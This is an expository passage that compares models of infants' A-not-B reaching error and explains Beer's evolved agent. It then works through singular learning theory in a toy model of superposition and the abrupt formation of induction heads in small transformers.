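In both models, perseveration requires a strong memory of earlier trials, so both predict that infants too young to form one won't perseverate. In Munakata's network, brief activity leaves only weak latent traces. In the field model, very young infants reach clumsily, along a different path each time, so their memories don't build up in one place. If only a third of each trace in the example lands on A, then A stands at 1.5 after six reaches, and B still wins at three seconds. If the error came instead from a missing concept or a poor memory that improves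 with age, the youngest infants should do worst.

Clearfield, Diedrich and colleagues tested 14 infants monthly from five to eight months of age (*Young infants reach correctly in A-not-B tasks*, 2006). Infants under seven months usually won't search for a hidden toy, so the experimenters used two visible discs with knobs. They waved one disc, waited three seconds and pushed both within reach. After six of these A trials, they waved the other disc.

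Perseveration rose from 15% of infants at five months to 85% at eight months. At five months, infants most commonly reached correctly on both A and B trials. At six months, only 8% did so, and most made mistakes even on the A trials. By seven months, most reached consistently to A and then perseverated. Clearfield and colleagues describe the youngest infants as more variable than flexible, because they respond to whatever is happening at the moment.

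This is the best evidence for either model, since both predictions preceded the experiment and most other theories implied the opposite. The sample was small, though, and the same infants came back every month, so practice may have affected the results.

A result that both models predicted can't help us choose between them, but two differences between the models might. Munakata built her network with a bias towards correct reaches on the A trials, while the field model allows mistakes on those trials. Infants did make such mistakes, especially at six and seven months. This slightly favours the field model, although Munakata could presumably weaken the bias without changing anything else.

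The two accounts also differ on what has to become stable. Munakata emphasised memory for what the infant sees, and Thelen's group emphasised the plan to reach. Clearfield and colleagues therefore followed two boys through their first year and recorded the path of the hand as they reached. One boy first reached at 18 weeks and perseverated from seven months, while the other first reached at 24 weeks and perseverated only at nine months. In both, perseveration appeared as reaches became straighter and their speed steadier. This fits Thelen's account, but the study followed only two infants, and the researchers divided up the reaching data after seeing when each boy perseverated.

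The effect of the wrist weights is harder to explain with Munakata's network. She could add units for the feel of the arm, so that a latent memory formed with heavy arms would have less influence on reaches with light ones. That would bring the two models very close. Clearfield and colleagues already call them formally similar, and think that seeing and reaching probably both contribute to the error.

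### Beer's agent

In *Phenomena and Mechanisms*, Abrahamsen and Bechtel count neural networks as mechanisms because they have organised parts and operations, so Munakata's model qualifies fairly easily. The field model's status as a mechanism is more controversial. The philosopher Joel Walmsley classed it as an explanation by law, because it is a single equation from which one can deduce what infants will do.

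Zednik replies that mathematics is a language, so one has to ask what the symbols stand for. The three inputs in the field model, unlike the relative phase of two fingers, are separate processes that combine to produce a reach, and the equation describes how. On this view, Thelen and colleagues broke the behaviour down into component operations, as mechanistic scientists do.

His clearer example is a simulation that Randall Beer published in 2003. An object falls towards an agent that can move only left or right. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven sensory neurons, five neurons in between and two motor neurons. Beer didn't write rules for telling the shapes apart, but used an artificial version of evolution to set the connections. The agent's horizontal position $x$ and the object's height $y$ change as

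$$\dot x = 5\,[\sigma(s_{13}+\theta_{13}) - \sigma(s_{14}+\theta_{14})], \qquad \dot y = -3$$

where $s_{13}$ and $s_{14}$ are the states of the motor neurons, the $\theta$s are fixed biases, and $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. So the motor neurons pull in opposite directions and the agent moves according to the difference.

The evolved agents unexpectedly moved from side to side beneath the falling object, apparently scanning it, before they settled under it or moved away. To explain this, Beer treated the agent and its environment as two parts that continually affect each other. For each position of the object, he worked out how fast and in which direction the agent would end up moving if its sensory input stayed fixed. This gave him a map of regions that draw the agent towards the object and regions that drive it away, and he laid the agent's actual paths over it. An agent turns round if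 it stays long enough in a region that pushes it the other way, and overshoots if it crosses the region quickly. The scanning is a series of these turns and overshoots. Changing the size of particular regions makes the agent catch or avoid the object more often, in ways one can predict from the map.

Beer also made a separate map for each of the five neurons between the senses and the motors. The maps for four of these neurons add up to roughly the map for the whole agent, and the fifth neuron does little. This closely resembles a circuit explanation, with differential equations describing what the components do.

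Some philosophers had thought such an analysis impossible when parts affect each other continuously, as they do in van Gelder's steam governor. Beer's success shows it is possible at least in a small system, though Zednik admits it may be much harder in larger ones. Zednik also concludes that the environment is part of the mechanism, whereas Bechtel prefers to locate the mechanisms of mental phenomena inside the head. Zednik seems to be right about scanning, because the agent's movements keep changing what it senses, and its back-and-forth motion depends on that feedback.

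### Looking for the field in the brain

Beer could inspect every neuron in his agent because he had built it. Nobody can do that with an infant, and Thelen and colleagues didn't identify their field with particular parts of the brain. This is a serious gap if a model explains only when its variables correspond to real parts, as Kaplan and Craver require.

Zednik answers that mechanistic explanations often begin as sketches, with the parts to be found later, and that Thelen and colleagues meant to discuss where in the brain such a field might be. That intention is weak evidence that the parts exist. The experiments are better evidence, because when researchers alter the cue, the delay or the feel of the arm, the error changes roughly as it would if the current cue and past reaches were separate influences. But this supports the division of the input more than the field itself, since Munakata's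 network accounts for much of the same behaviour without a field. The network's units don't correspond to identified neurons either, so the field's missing anatomy is no reason to prefer the network.

Diamond thought that Thelen's group had dismissed the prefrontal cortex too easily. In 1989 she and Patricia Goldman-Rakic reported that monkeys with damage to part of this region made the A-not-B error at delays of two to five seconds, much as infants of seven and a half to nine months do. Monkeys with damage to the parietal cortex, further back, did not. This evidence is about as close as the case comes to an ablation, and it links the error to a brain region, but that region could keep the cue active in either model.

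Some neural evidence favours a field. In 2003 Annette Bastian, Schöner and Alexa Riehle recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys that had partial advance information about where to reach. Activity was spread across neurons tuned to the possible directions, then narrowed to one direction after the final signal. A field should behave this way, although the recordings came from trained monkeys and not from infants searching for toys.

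Similar fields have also been useful elsewhere, and Spencer, Austin and Schutte review their application to spatial memory in *Contributions of dynamic systems theory to cognitive development*. Yet in *Making Sense of Developmental Dynamics*, a look back over 20 years of the dynamic approach to child development, Spencer still counted among its core challenges the dynamics of neural systems and the need to define clearly what learning in development is. Both models of the A-not-B error leave the second challenge open, because the modeller has to change each model by hand to represent an older infant.

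## A toy network whose transitions can be calculated

In a neural network, gradient descent makes the kind of changes that the modellers of infants' reaching made by hand. If the network is small enough, researchers can calculate which solutions are available and when one should replace another. The best-known example is the toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022.

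A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its internal activity. Superposition means storing more features than that space has dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the features can interfere with one another.

### Six features in two dimensions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct all six. Only one of the six is active in any example, with a strength $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The network computes

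$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The matrix $W$ gives each feature $i$ an arrow $W_i$ in the plane, $b$ gives each output a bias, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When feature $i$ is active, output $j$ is $\text{ReLU}(\mu\, W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)$. A feature therefore leaks into another feature's output if their arrows point in similar directions, though a negative bias can block small leaks.

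The solutions that matter are mostly regular polygons, with the arrows pointing from the centre to the corners. In the 4-gon, the biases are zero and four arrows of length 1 stand at right angles, so neighbouring arrows don't interfere. ReLU removes the negative signal between opposite arrows, so the network reconstructs four features perfectly. It outputs zero for the other two features. Each of these is active in a sixth of examples, with an average squared strength of 1/3 when active, so each adds 1/18 to the loss, for a total of 0.111.

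The 6-gon stores all six features, but none perfectly. Its arrows have length 1.32 and its biases are −0.62. A feature at full strength produces about 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each neighbour's, and a feature weaker than about 0.35 produces nothing. The loss is still much lower, at 0.048. The 5-gon's loss is in between, at 0.069.

The polygons explain how a finished network reconstructs its input, much as a circuit would, but not why training produces one polygon rather than another. The gradient is zero at every polygon, so gradient descent can spend a long time near any of them.

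### Measuring degeneracy

To compare the polygons, researchers need to know how degenerate each one is as well as its loss. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures this. Let $K$ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its value at the solution. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings with $K < \epsilon$ shrinks as

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC and $c$ is a constant. (Some solutions need an extra logarithmic factor.) The table works this out for three simple cases.

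| $K$ | Where $K < \epsilon$ | Size of this region | $\lambda$ | Effect of dividing $\epsilon$ by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | 16 times smaller |
| $(u+v)^2$ | a strip along the line $u = -v$ | proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 4 times smaller |
| $u^4$ | an interval around $u = 0$ | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 2 times smaller |

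The strip is an example from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. It has two weights, but the data determine only their sum, so $u$ can rise by any amount if $v$ falls by the same amount. With $u^4$, the data do determine the weight, but only loosely, because the loss is so flat near its minimum.

If the data constrain all $d$ weights quadratically, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, and each completely free direction lowers it by 1/2. The toy network has 18 weights, twelve for the arrows and six for the biases. At the 6-gon, the only free direction is rotation of the whole polygon, so $\lambda = 17/2 = 8.5$. The 5-gon also leaves the sixth feature's arrow and bias free, which adds three free directions, so $\lambda = 7$.

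*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) also interprets $\lambda$ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights to halve an error that is already small. In this sense, a solution with a higher LLC is more complex.

### Why more data favour the more accurate solution

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same function. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting rather than choosing one. It starts with probabilities called the prior and uses the data to update these probabilities to the posterior. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of a setting with loss $L$ is its prior probability multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{-nL}$.

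The posterior probability around a solution depends on both the loss there and the number of nearby settings that do almost as well. A setting counts for much only if its loss is within about $1/n$ of the solution's. The volume of such settings is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, from the volume law with $\epsilon = 1/n$. The total is therefore about $e^{-nL} \times n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy:

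$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The solution with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. With few examples, a difference in $\lambda$ can outweigh a difference in loss. But $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, so a more accurate solution eventually has lower free energy even if it is more complex.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a $\lambda$ of 5, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.09 and a $\lambda$ of 25.

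| Examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 263 |
| 19,800 | 2,029 | 2,029 |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,288 |

The two free energies are equal when $0.01n = 20\log n$, at about $n = 19{,}800$. The change is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. The simple solution's posterior probability is over 1,000 times the accurate one's at 19,000 examples, but by 21,000 the accurate solution is over 50,000 times more probable. As with the rate of movement in the finger example, the amount of data rises smoothly and the favoured state changes at a critical value.

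### Polygons in the posterior and in training

Chen and colleagues tested this on the toy network. Using the free energy formula with an added term for the prior, they predicted that the 6-gon would overtake the 5-gon at 601 examples. They then sampled weights from the posterior at various dataset sizes and classified them by polygon. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon at between 600 and 700 examples.

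This is impressive because they fitted no number in the calculation to the samples. But the prior matters a good deal. Without it the formula gives about 445, and the group treated the prior approximately. They also warn against reading much into agreement below 400 examples, where the samples became hard to classify.

They then trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting some runs near a 4-gon and others from weights drawn from the posterior at 100 examples. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. On these plateaus the weights were close to one of the known solutions, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. Some runs moved between versions of the 4-gon with different biases. Others went from a 4-gon to the 5-gon, and then to a variant called 5+, in which the output for the ignored feature is always 1/12, the feature's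 average value.

The clearest transition in the posterior is from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but the group never saw gradient descent make it. They suggest it may just be very unlikely at any one step. A Bayesian transition need not occur in training, for instance if a region of high loss separates the two solutions.

Chen and colleagues proposed a connection in the other direction, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the second should overtake the first in the posterior at some amount of data. A move to a solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC would count against the hypothesis, because that solution would normally have had more posterior probability at every amount of data, so there would be no crossing. They saw no such case. Their free energy calculations supported an antecedent for every transition except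 two between versions of the 4-gon, where the results were inconclusive.

However, the hypothesis is weaker than it may sound. The 5+ solution has a loss of 0.062 and a $\lambda$ of 8.5, so by the formula it becomes more probable than the 5-gon at about 1,600 examples. By then the 6-gon has nearly all the posterior probability, so a Bayesian learner has already nearly ruled out both solutions. Gradient descent still moved from one to the other, with only 1,000 examples.

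### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The main objection to applying this theory to real networks is that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling. A Bayesian learner compares all weight settings at once and goes through transitions as the number of examples grows, whereas gradient descent follows a single path, usually on a fixed set of examples, and goes through transitions over the course of training steps.

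In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, who had worked on the toy model with Chen, said that the step from Bayesian transitions to transitions in gradient descent had no rigorous justification. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the link conjectural. *Math for AI safety* (2026) is slightly more optimistic, because Khan and Rue have derived gradient descent with small batches as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Their derivation makes the comparison less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian transitions also occur in gradient descent.

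Some experimental evidence suggests that the way a network is trained affects its degeneracy. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with various settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to lower estimated LLCs and better accuracy on new images. The training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so it could not have shown the difference.

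*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) offers a possible explanation by analogy with thermodynamics. It hypothesises that gradient descent at a fixed learning rate minimises $U - TS$, where $U$ is the expected training loss, $S$ measures how widely the weights spread out, and $T$ is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. A higher learning rate would then favour valleys with more volume, as the ResNet18 results suggest. This free energy differs from Watanabe's, though both trade loss against volume.

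*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) comes closer to a mechanism. It models training as continuous gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, and studies how the weights drift among zero-loss solutions when the learning rate is very small.

The loss $u^4v^2$, a case of Larsson's main example, is zero along both axes, but $\lambda$ is 1/2 at a typical point on the $u$-axis and 1/4 at a typical point on the $v$-axis. If the weights start on the $u$-axis, noise keeps moving $v$ away from zero and the gradient pushes it back. The valley around the axis is wider where $u$ is smaller, and the average effect is a drift in $u$ of about $-2/u$. The pull towards zero therefore grows from 2 at $u = 1$ to 20 at $u = 0.1$. When the weights reach the $v$-axis, they can't leave it. The noise has moved them to a more degenerate solution,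 although the loss was essentially zero throughout.

Larsson shows that a similar bias should appear for a wide class of losses, but doesn't prove that training converges to the behaviour described. Noise from small batches is stronger in some directions than in others, and the result doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose loss isn't smooth enough. The result also concerns movement among solutions with the same loss. The toy network's transitions lowered the loss and raised the LLC, so they need a different explanation.

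Researchers can also use the theory without assuming that training is Bayesian. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the weights at each checkpoint as the centre of a separate, local Bayesian model. The LLC then describes the landscape around that checkpoint, regardless of how training reached it. This use of the theory is safer, but it no longer explains why training took the path it did.

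### Estimates that depend on the sampler

For most networks nobody can calculate the LLC exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by drawing many weight settings near the solution $w^*$ and measuring how much worse they do on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\overline{L} - L(w^*)\right)$$

where $\overline{L}$ is their average loss. With 1,000 examples and an average rise in loss of 0.05, the estimate is about 7.2. The usual sampler takes gradient steps, adds noise to each one, and pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ so that they don't wander off.

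In the toy network, the sampler sometimes moved from a 4-gon to a solution with lower loss, which made the estimated LLC negative, although a true LLC can't be. Chen and colleagues could prevent this with smaller steps, and even the faulty estimates ranked the solutions correctly.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compares five samplers on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step such as ReLU between them. The exact LLC of these networks can be calculated. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many runs of the usual sampler broke down at the step sizes that suited it. It also underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions. Versions that adapt the step size to each weight were more reliable, though they overestimated the LLC at less degenerate solutions.

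Existing proofs that such samplers work rely on assumptions that fail for deep linear networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining the samplers' success as an open problem. In a small language model, where no exact answer was available, they found that the usual sampler could return a plausible but wrong estimate without warning.

The difficulty is worse in larger models. Ji and colleagues report that, in a language model with about a billion weights, the standard settings move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions, so the samples no longer describe the neighbourhood of the trained model. Pulling the samples towards the trained weights strongly enough to keep the predictions the same leaves an estimate that reflects only the prior. Researchers who track the LLC through the training of language models therefore rely more on its rises and falls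 than on its exact value.

### Does a low LLC mean a simple function?

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) focuses on generalisation. The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent worried Skalse little, because experiments suggest that their results are similar. Large networks can fit even randomly labelled data, so they could easily fit real data in ways that fail on new examples, yet they usually generalise well. Some supporters of the theory had suggested that this is because solutions with a low LLC are simple functions, and simple functions generalise.

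Skalse replied that a low LLC need not mean a simple function. He imagined a machine that fits polynomials, in which the coefficient of $x^2$ is the product of three weights and that of $x^4$ is the product of five. Both functions pass through the point (1, 1). Skalse argued that $x^4$ has the lower LLC because its weights can vary in more ways without changing the function. The machine would then favour the more complicated function.

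Murfet wasn't sure the LLCs in this example were as Skalse said, but agreed that one could build a machine with this property. He answered that the LLC measures how much more information is needed to refine weights that are already nearly right, an amount that depends on the model. It was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself.

Others argued that the two go together in neural networks. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and someone trains a network with four. The spare neuron leaves some weights free to vary, so the LLC is lower than it would be if the data required all four. Skalse thought this link probably held for neural networks in general, but considered it an extra assumption about them rather than a result of the theory.

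Murfet and Skalse ended up largely in agreement. The theory explains much of how a model with a huge number of weights can generalise at all. For a Bayesian learner trained on $n$ examples, the expected error on new data beyond the unavoidable minimum is about $\lambda/n$, and $\lambda$ can be far below half the number of weights. With 10,000 examples, a model with 1,000 weights would have an excess error of 0.05 if the data determined every weight, but only 0.005 if $\lambda$ were 50. Murfet conceded that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks in particular should have low LLCs on real data, and Skalse said that this was exactly the criticism. Both thought the theory more promising as an account of phase transitions.

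Even for the toy network, the free energy formula becomes exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the errors could be enormous, perhaps growing exponentially with the number of weights. Murfet thinks only experiments can settle how much data is enough. About 600 examples were enough for a network with 18 weights, but we can infer little from that about how many a language model with billions of weights would need.

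## Induction heads: a circuit that appears abruptly

Language models also go through an abrupt change early in training. Researchers can't calculate a language model's transitions in advance, as they did for the toy network, but they understand the circuit that forms during this one unusually well. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues used the weights of a small transformer to work out how the circuit operates. Later work followed its formation through training and, in a few cases, altered that process.

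### Finding the earlier match

Suppose a model has read "blue kettle hums blue" and has to predict the next word, treating each word as one token. "Kettle" is generally unlikely to follow "blue", but it did earlier in this text. Two attention heads in different layers can use that earlier occurrence to predict "kettle".

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the preceding token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream.

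| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | nothing |
| 2 | kettle | "blue" came before |
| 3 | hums | "kettle" came before |
| 4 | blue | "hums" came before |

The head in the later layer is the induction head. Any attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position so far, and attends most to the positions whose keys match the query. At position 4, the induction head's query contains "blue", and its keys contain whatever the previous-token head added. Only position 2 matches. If the match scores 4 and the other three positions score 0, the share of attention that goes to position 2 is

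$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3} \approx 0.95$$

The induction head then copies the token at that position, which makes "kettle" more likely as the next word. If the text continues with "kettle", the same steps make "hums" more likely, so the circuit can repeat a passage of any length.

A standard one-layer transformer can't do this. Its heads all run in parallel, so no key can contain another head's output about the previous token.

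The rule works for any pair of words, even pairs absent from the training data. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier match and make that token more likely. This definition does not specify the mechanism. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the group saw signs of a second method, in which an earlier head finds the previous "blue" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

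### What changed at the same time

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads account for in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion weights, and trained each once. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

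In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss, which had been levelling off, briefly fell faster. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

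The models' predictions also changed as expected from the circuit, and some got worse. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, a model got much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" came before "Dursley".

All of this evidence shows only that the changes coincide in time. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the models may learn in this window to combine heads from different layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each of the larger models, so changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous.

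To get beyond coincidence, they changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of $s$ between 0 and 1. The key at "kettle" can now contain "blue" without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The architecture therefore affects when in-context learning appears. Smeared keys might help other mechanisms too, so this doesn't quite show that induction heads cause in-context learning.

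The ablations are more direct evidence. In small attention-only models (those without MLPs), removing induction heads from the trained network removed almost all of its in-context learning. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the heads and MLPs may interact, so it is hard to say how much is due to the heads alone. The group had no ablations for its full-scale models. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still claim causal support only for attention-only models.

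For the largest model, the evidence consists of examples of heads that copy random sequences and also do more abstract things. One attended to the matching word in a sentence's translation. Another was given a list in which each line paired a month or colour with an animal or fruit, followed by a number for the type of pair. At each new line, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples make it plausible that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, as Olsson and colleagues proposed, but a few chosen heads can't establish it.

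### Why the change is sudden

None of this explains why the circuit appears so abruptly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a task that requires in-context learning. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model has to give that character's label. The labels change at random between inputs, so memorising them doesn't help.

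For a long stretch, the model was right about half the time. It had learned to choose one of the two labels in the input rather than one of the other three possible labels, but not to match each label to its character. Then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

The group's explanation is that the circuit has several parts, and none of them is much use until the others work. A simple model shows how this delays learning. Suppose success depends on the product of three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the target is 1:

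$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \dot a = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

Gradient descent hardly changes any one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ while the other two are small. Suppose all three start at 0.1, and an experimenter can hold some of them at their final value of 1 from the beginning. Singh and colleagues call this clamping.

| Clamped at 1 | Initial rate of change of $a$ | Time for the product to reach 0.5 |
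|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| $c$ | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With nothing clamped, the product stays below 0.1 for about 8 units of time, then passes 0.5 just over one unit later. With two numbers clamped, the third improves smoothly from the start, with no plateau. So a plateau that remains after clamping is a sign that at least two parts still have to develop together.

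Singh and colleagues did the same to the transformer by fixing selected activations throughout training. When they supplied perfect previous-token attention from the start, the model still went through much the same abrupt change. When they supplied everything the first layer contributes, the change took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation, the model's ability to copy labels improved smoothly. When they supplied copying instead, a short plateau remained, so matching must have more than one part.

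They concluded that three subcircuits set the timing. One finds and records the previous token, another matches the current token against those records, and the third copies the label to the output. When the group increased the number of possible labels, the model learned to match as quickly as before but took much longer to learn to copy, and the whole transition came later. Increasing the number of characters delayed matching instead. Earlier researchers had mostly concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

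The developmental explanation depends on the circuit explanation, because the researchers had to know the steps of the circuit before they could decide what to clamp. Each subcircuit forms much faster on its own than the full circuit does, so training subcircuits separately may also help predict how a change in the data will affect when the full circuit forms, without waiting for a full run. Singh and colleagues suggest this, but they worked only with very small models and synthetic data.

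The same experiments show that ablating heads one at a time can understate what each head can do. All eight heads in the trained network's second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect, because the remaining heads compensated. The strongest head alone was enough for 98% accuracy, and so were the other seven without it. Networks with only one second-layer head throughout training also learned the task, but later, so the extra heads seem to have sped up learning.

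Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) took the mathematics further in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the context length, so it should take about four times as long when the input is twice as long. Like the equation for finger movements, this account describes a large system with a few quantities. Here, though, the quantities describe the weights that implement the circuit, so there is no question whether they correspond to its parts.

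Other abrupt improvements also seem to follow hidden progress. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied mainly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks. Attention patterns improved during the plateau while performance did not, and intervening on attention changed how long the plateau lasted.

### The same approach applied to grammar

The closest parallel outside in-context learning is an experiment by Angelica Chen and colleagues on a model that fills in missing words. When they suppressed grammatical attention patterns during training, the model took longer to master grammar.

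According to Singh and colleagues, Chen's group intervened mainly by adding a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \kappa R$$

Here $R$ measures how strongly the model's attention follows grammatical links, and a positive $\kappa$ penalises it. Unlike clamping, this method doesn't require the experimenters to know the finished computation and supply it. But it is less precise, because the penalty changes what gradient descent is minimising. That may disturb other things the model is learning, which could cause some of the delay in grammar. The result is still much stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. Olsson and colleagues never intervened on the formation of induction heads in this way, and their smeared keys altered the architecture for every head at once.

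Two measures of the model's complexity spiked as the grammatical attention formed. Researchers have used another complexity measure, the LLC, to track the induction circuit.

### Stages in the loss landscape

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a two-layer attention-only transformer, a small language model, into five stages, with boundaries at plateaus in the estimated LLC. This required no knowledge of circuits. They chose this model so that they could compare its stages with what researchers already knew about induction heads.

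| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | statistics of word pairs |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common longer phrases, use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads, in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing the group could identify |

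The group could detect the stages from geometry alone, using the LLC, but they needed measures from earlier work on an already familiar circuit to recognise what was changing. To fill in the third and fourth rows, for instance, they scored each head on how much it attended to the previous token and to the token after an earlier match.

The stages are also fairly coarse. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream, before the group could detect any resulting change in the model's outputs.

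In singular learning theory's standard transition, the loss falls and the LLC rises, but in the third stage both fell. Taken at face value, this would count against the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. However, the fall in the LLC is small, and the theory strictly defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in mid-training probably isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of such stages an open problem. The journal version of their paper, published in 2025, replaces "drives" in an earlier version's title with "and", and leaves the search for a causal link to future work.

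A second model in the same study, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Its loss on typical inputs then kept falling slowly for hundreds of thousands of steps, while it got worse at inferring the rule when the inputs were much larger than usual. This decline was not visible in the ordinary loss. The LLC did change markedly, falling by 56 over the two stages, but nobody could have worked out from it what was going wrong. The researchers found the problem by testing the model on outliers.

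### Measuring one head at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, returned to the same language model with a more selective measure. They calculated an LLC for a single head by letting only that head's weights vary. They could also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, instead of on the training data.

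Heads of the same type had similar LLC curves over training. When a clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types that the researchers had assigned independently, based on the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads with low LLCs followed simple rules such as induction, while heads with higher LLCs tended to have memorised more phrases. These results are encouraging for the method, but they mostly confirmed a classification that the researchers could have made without it.

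In one case, the group used the geometry to predict a head's function before testing it. The model had two induction heads, and at the end of training their LLCs were almost equal on ordinary text, but one head's was clearly higher on code. The group predicted that this head would specialise in the kinds of repetition common in code. Ablating it did the most harm to predictions that involved punctuation and special characters.

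Their larger discovery was a circuit for multigrams, common sequences of usually three or four tokens that may have gaps between them. A single head can handle a simple multigram, but more complicated ones might require heads in both layers. A two-layer transformer behaves much like a one-layer one until about the third stage, so the group expected any such coordination between layers to begin then. They measured the heads' LLCs on text that contains only the simpler patterns, generated by a one-layer transformer. From the third stage on, the LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads fell, as though the heads were losing what they had memorised.

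The researchers then used circuit methods, starting with ablation. They found that one first-layer head mattered for one set of phrases at step 8,500 and a quite different set by the end of training, when it helped to match closing brackets. A second-layer head changed in the same way. They then used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, and found that the second-layer head had come to depend on the first-layer heads when brackets were nested. This dependence began at the point in training they would expect from the LLCs.

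Geometry helped the researchers find this circuit by showing them which heads to examine and when. But they chose the one-layer comparison because they already knew what one-layer transformers can do. They also needed ablation and patching, without which they would have had only a pattern of falling numbers.

### Grouping tokens by their effects

Both measures so far start from the weights. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, started from the tokens a model has to predict and asked which heads matter for each. They used a quantity called the susceptibility. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows some text $x$, it is

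$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[\Delta L_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right]$$

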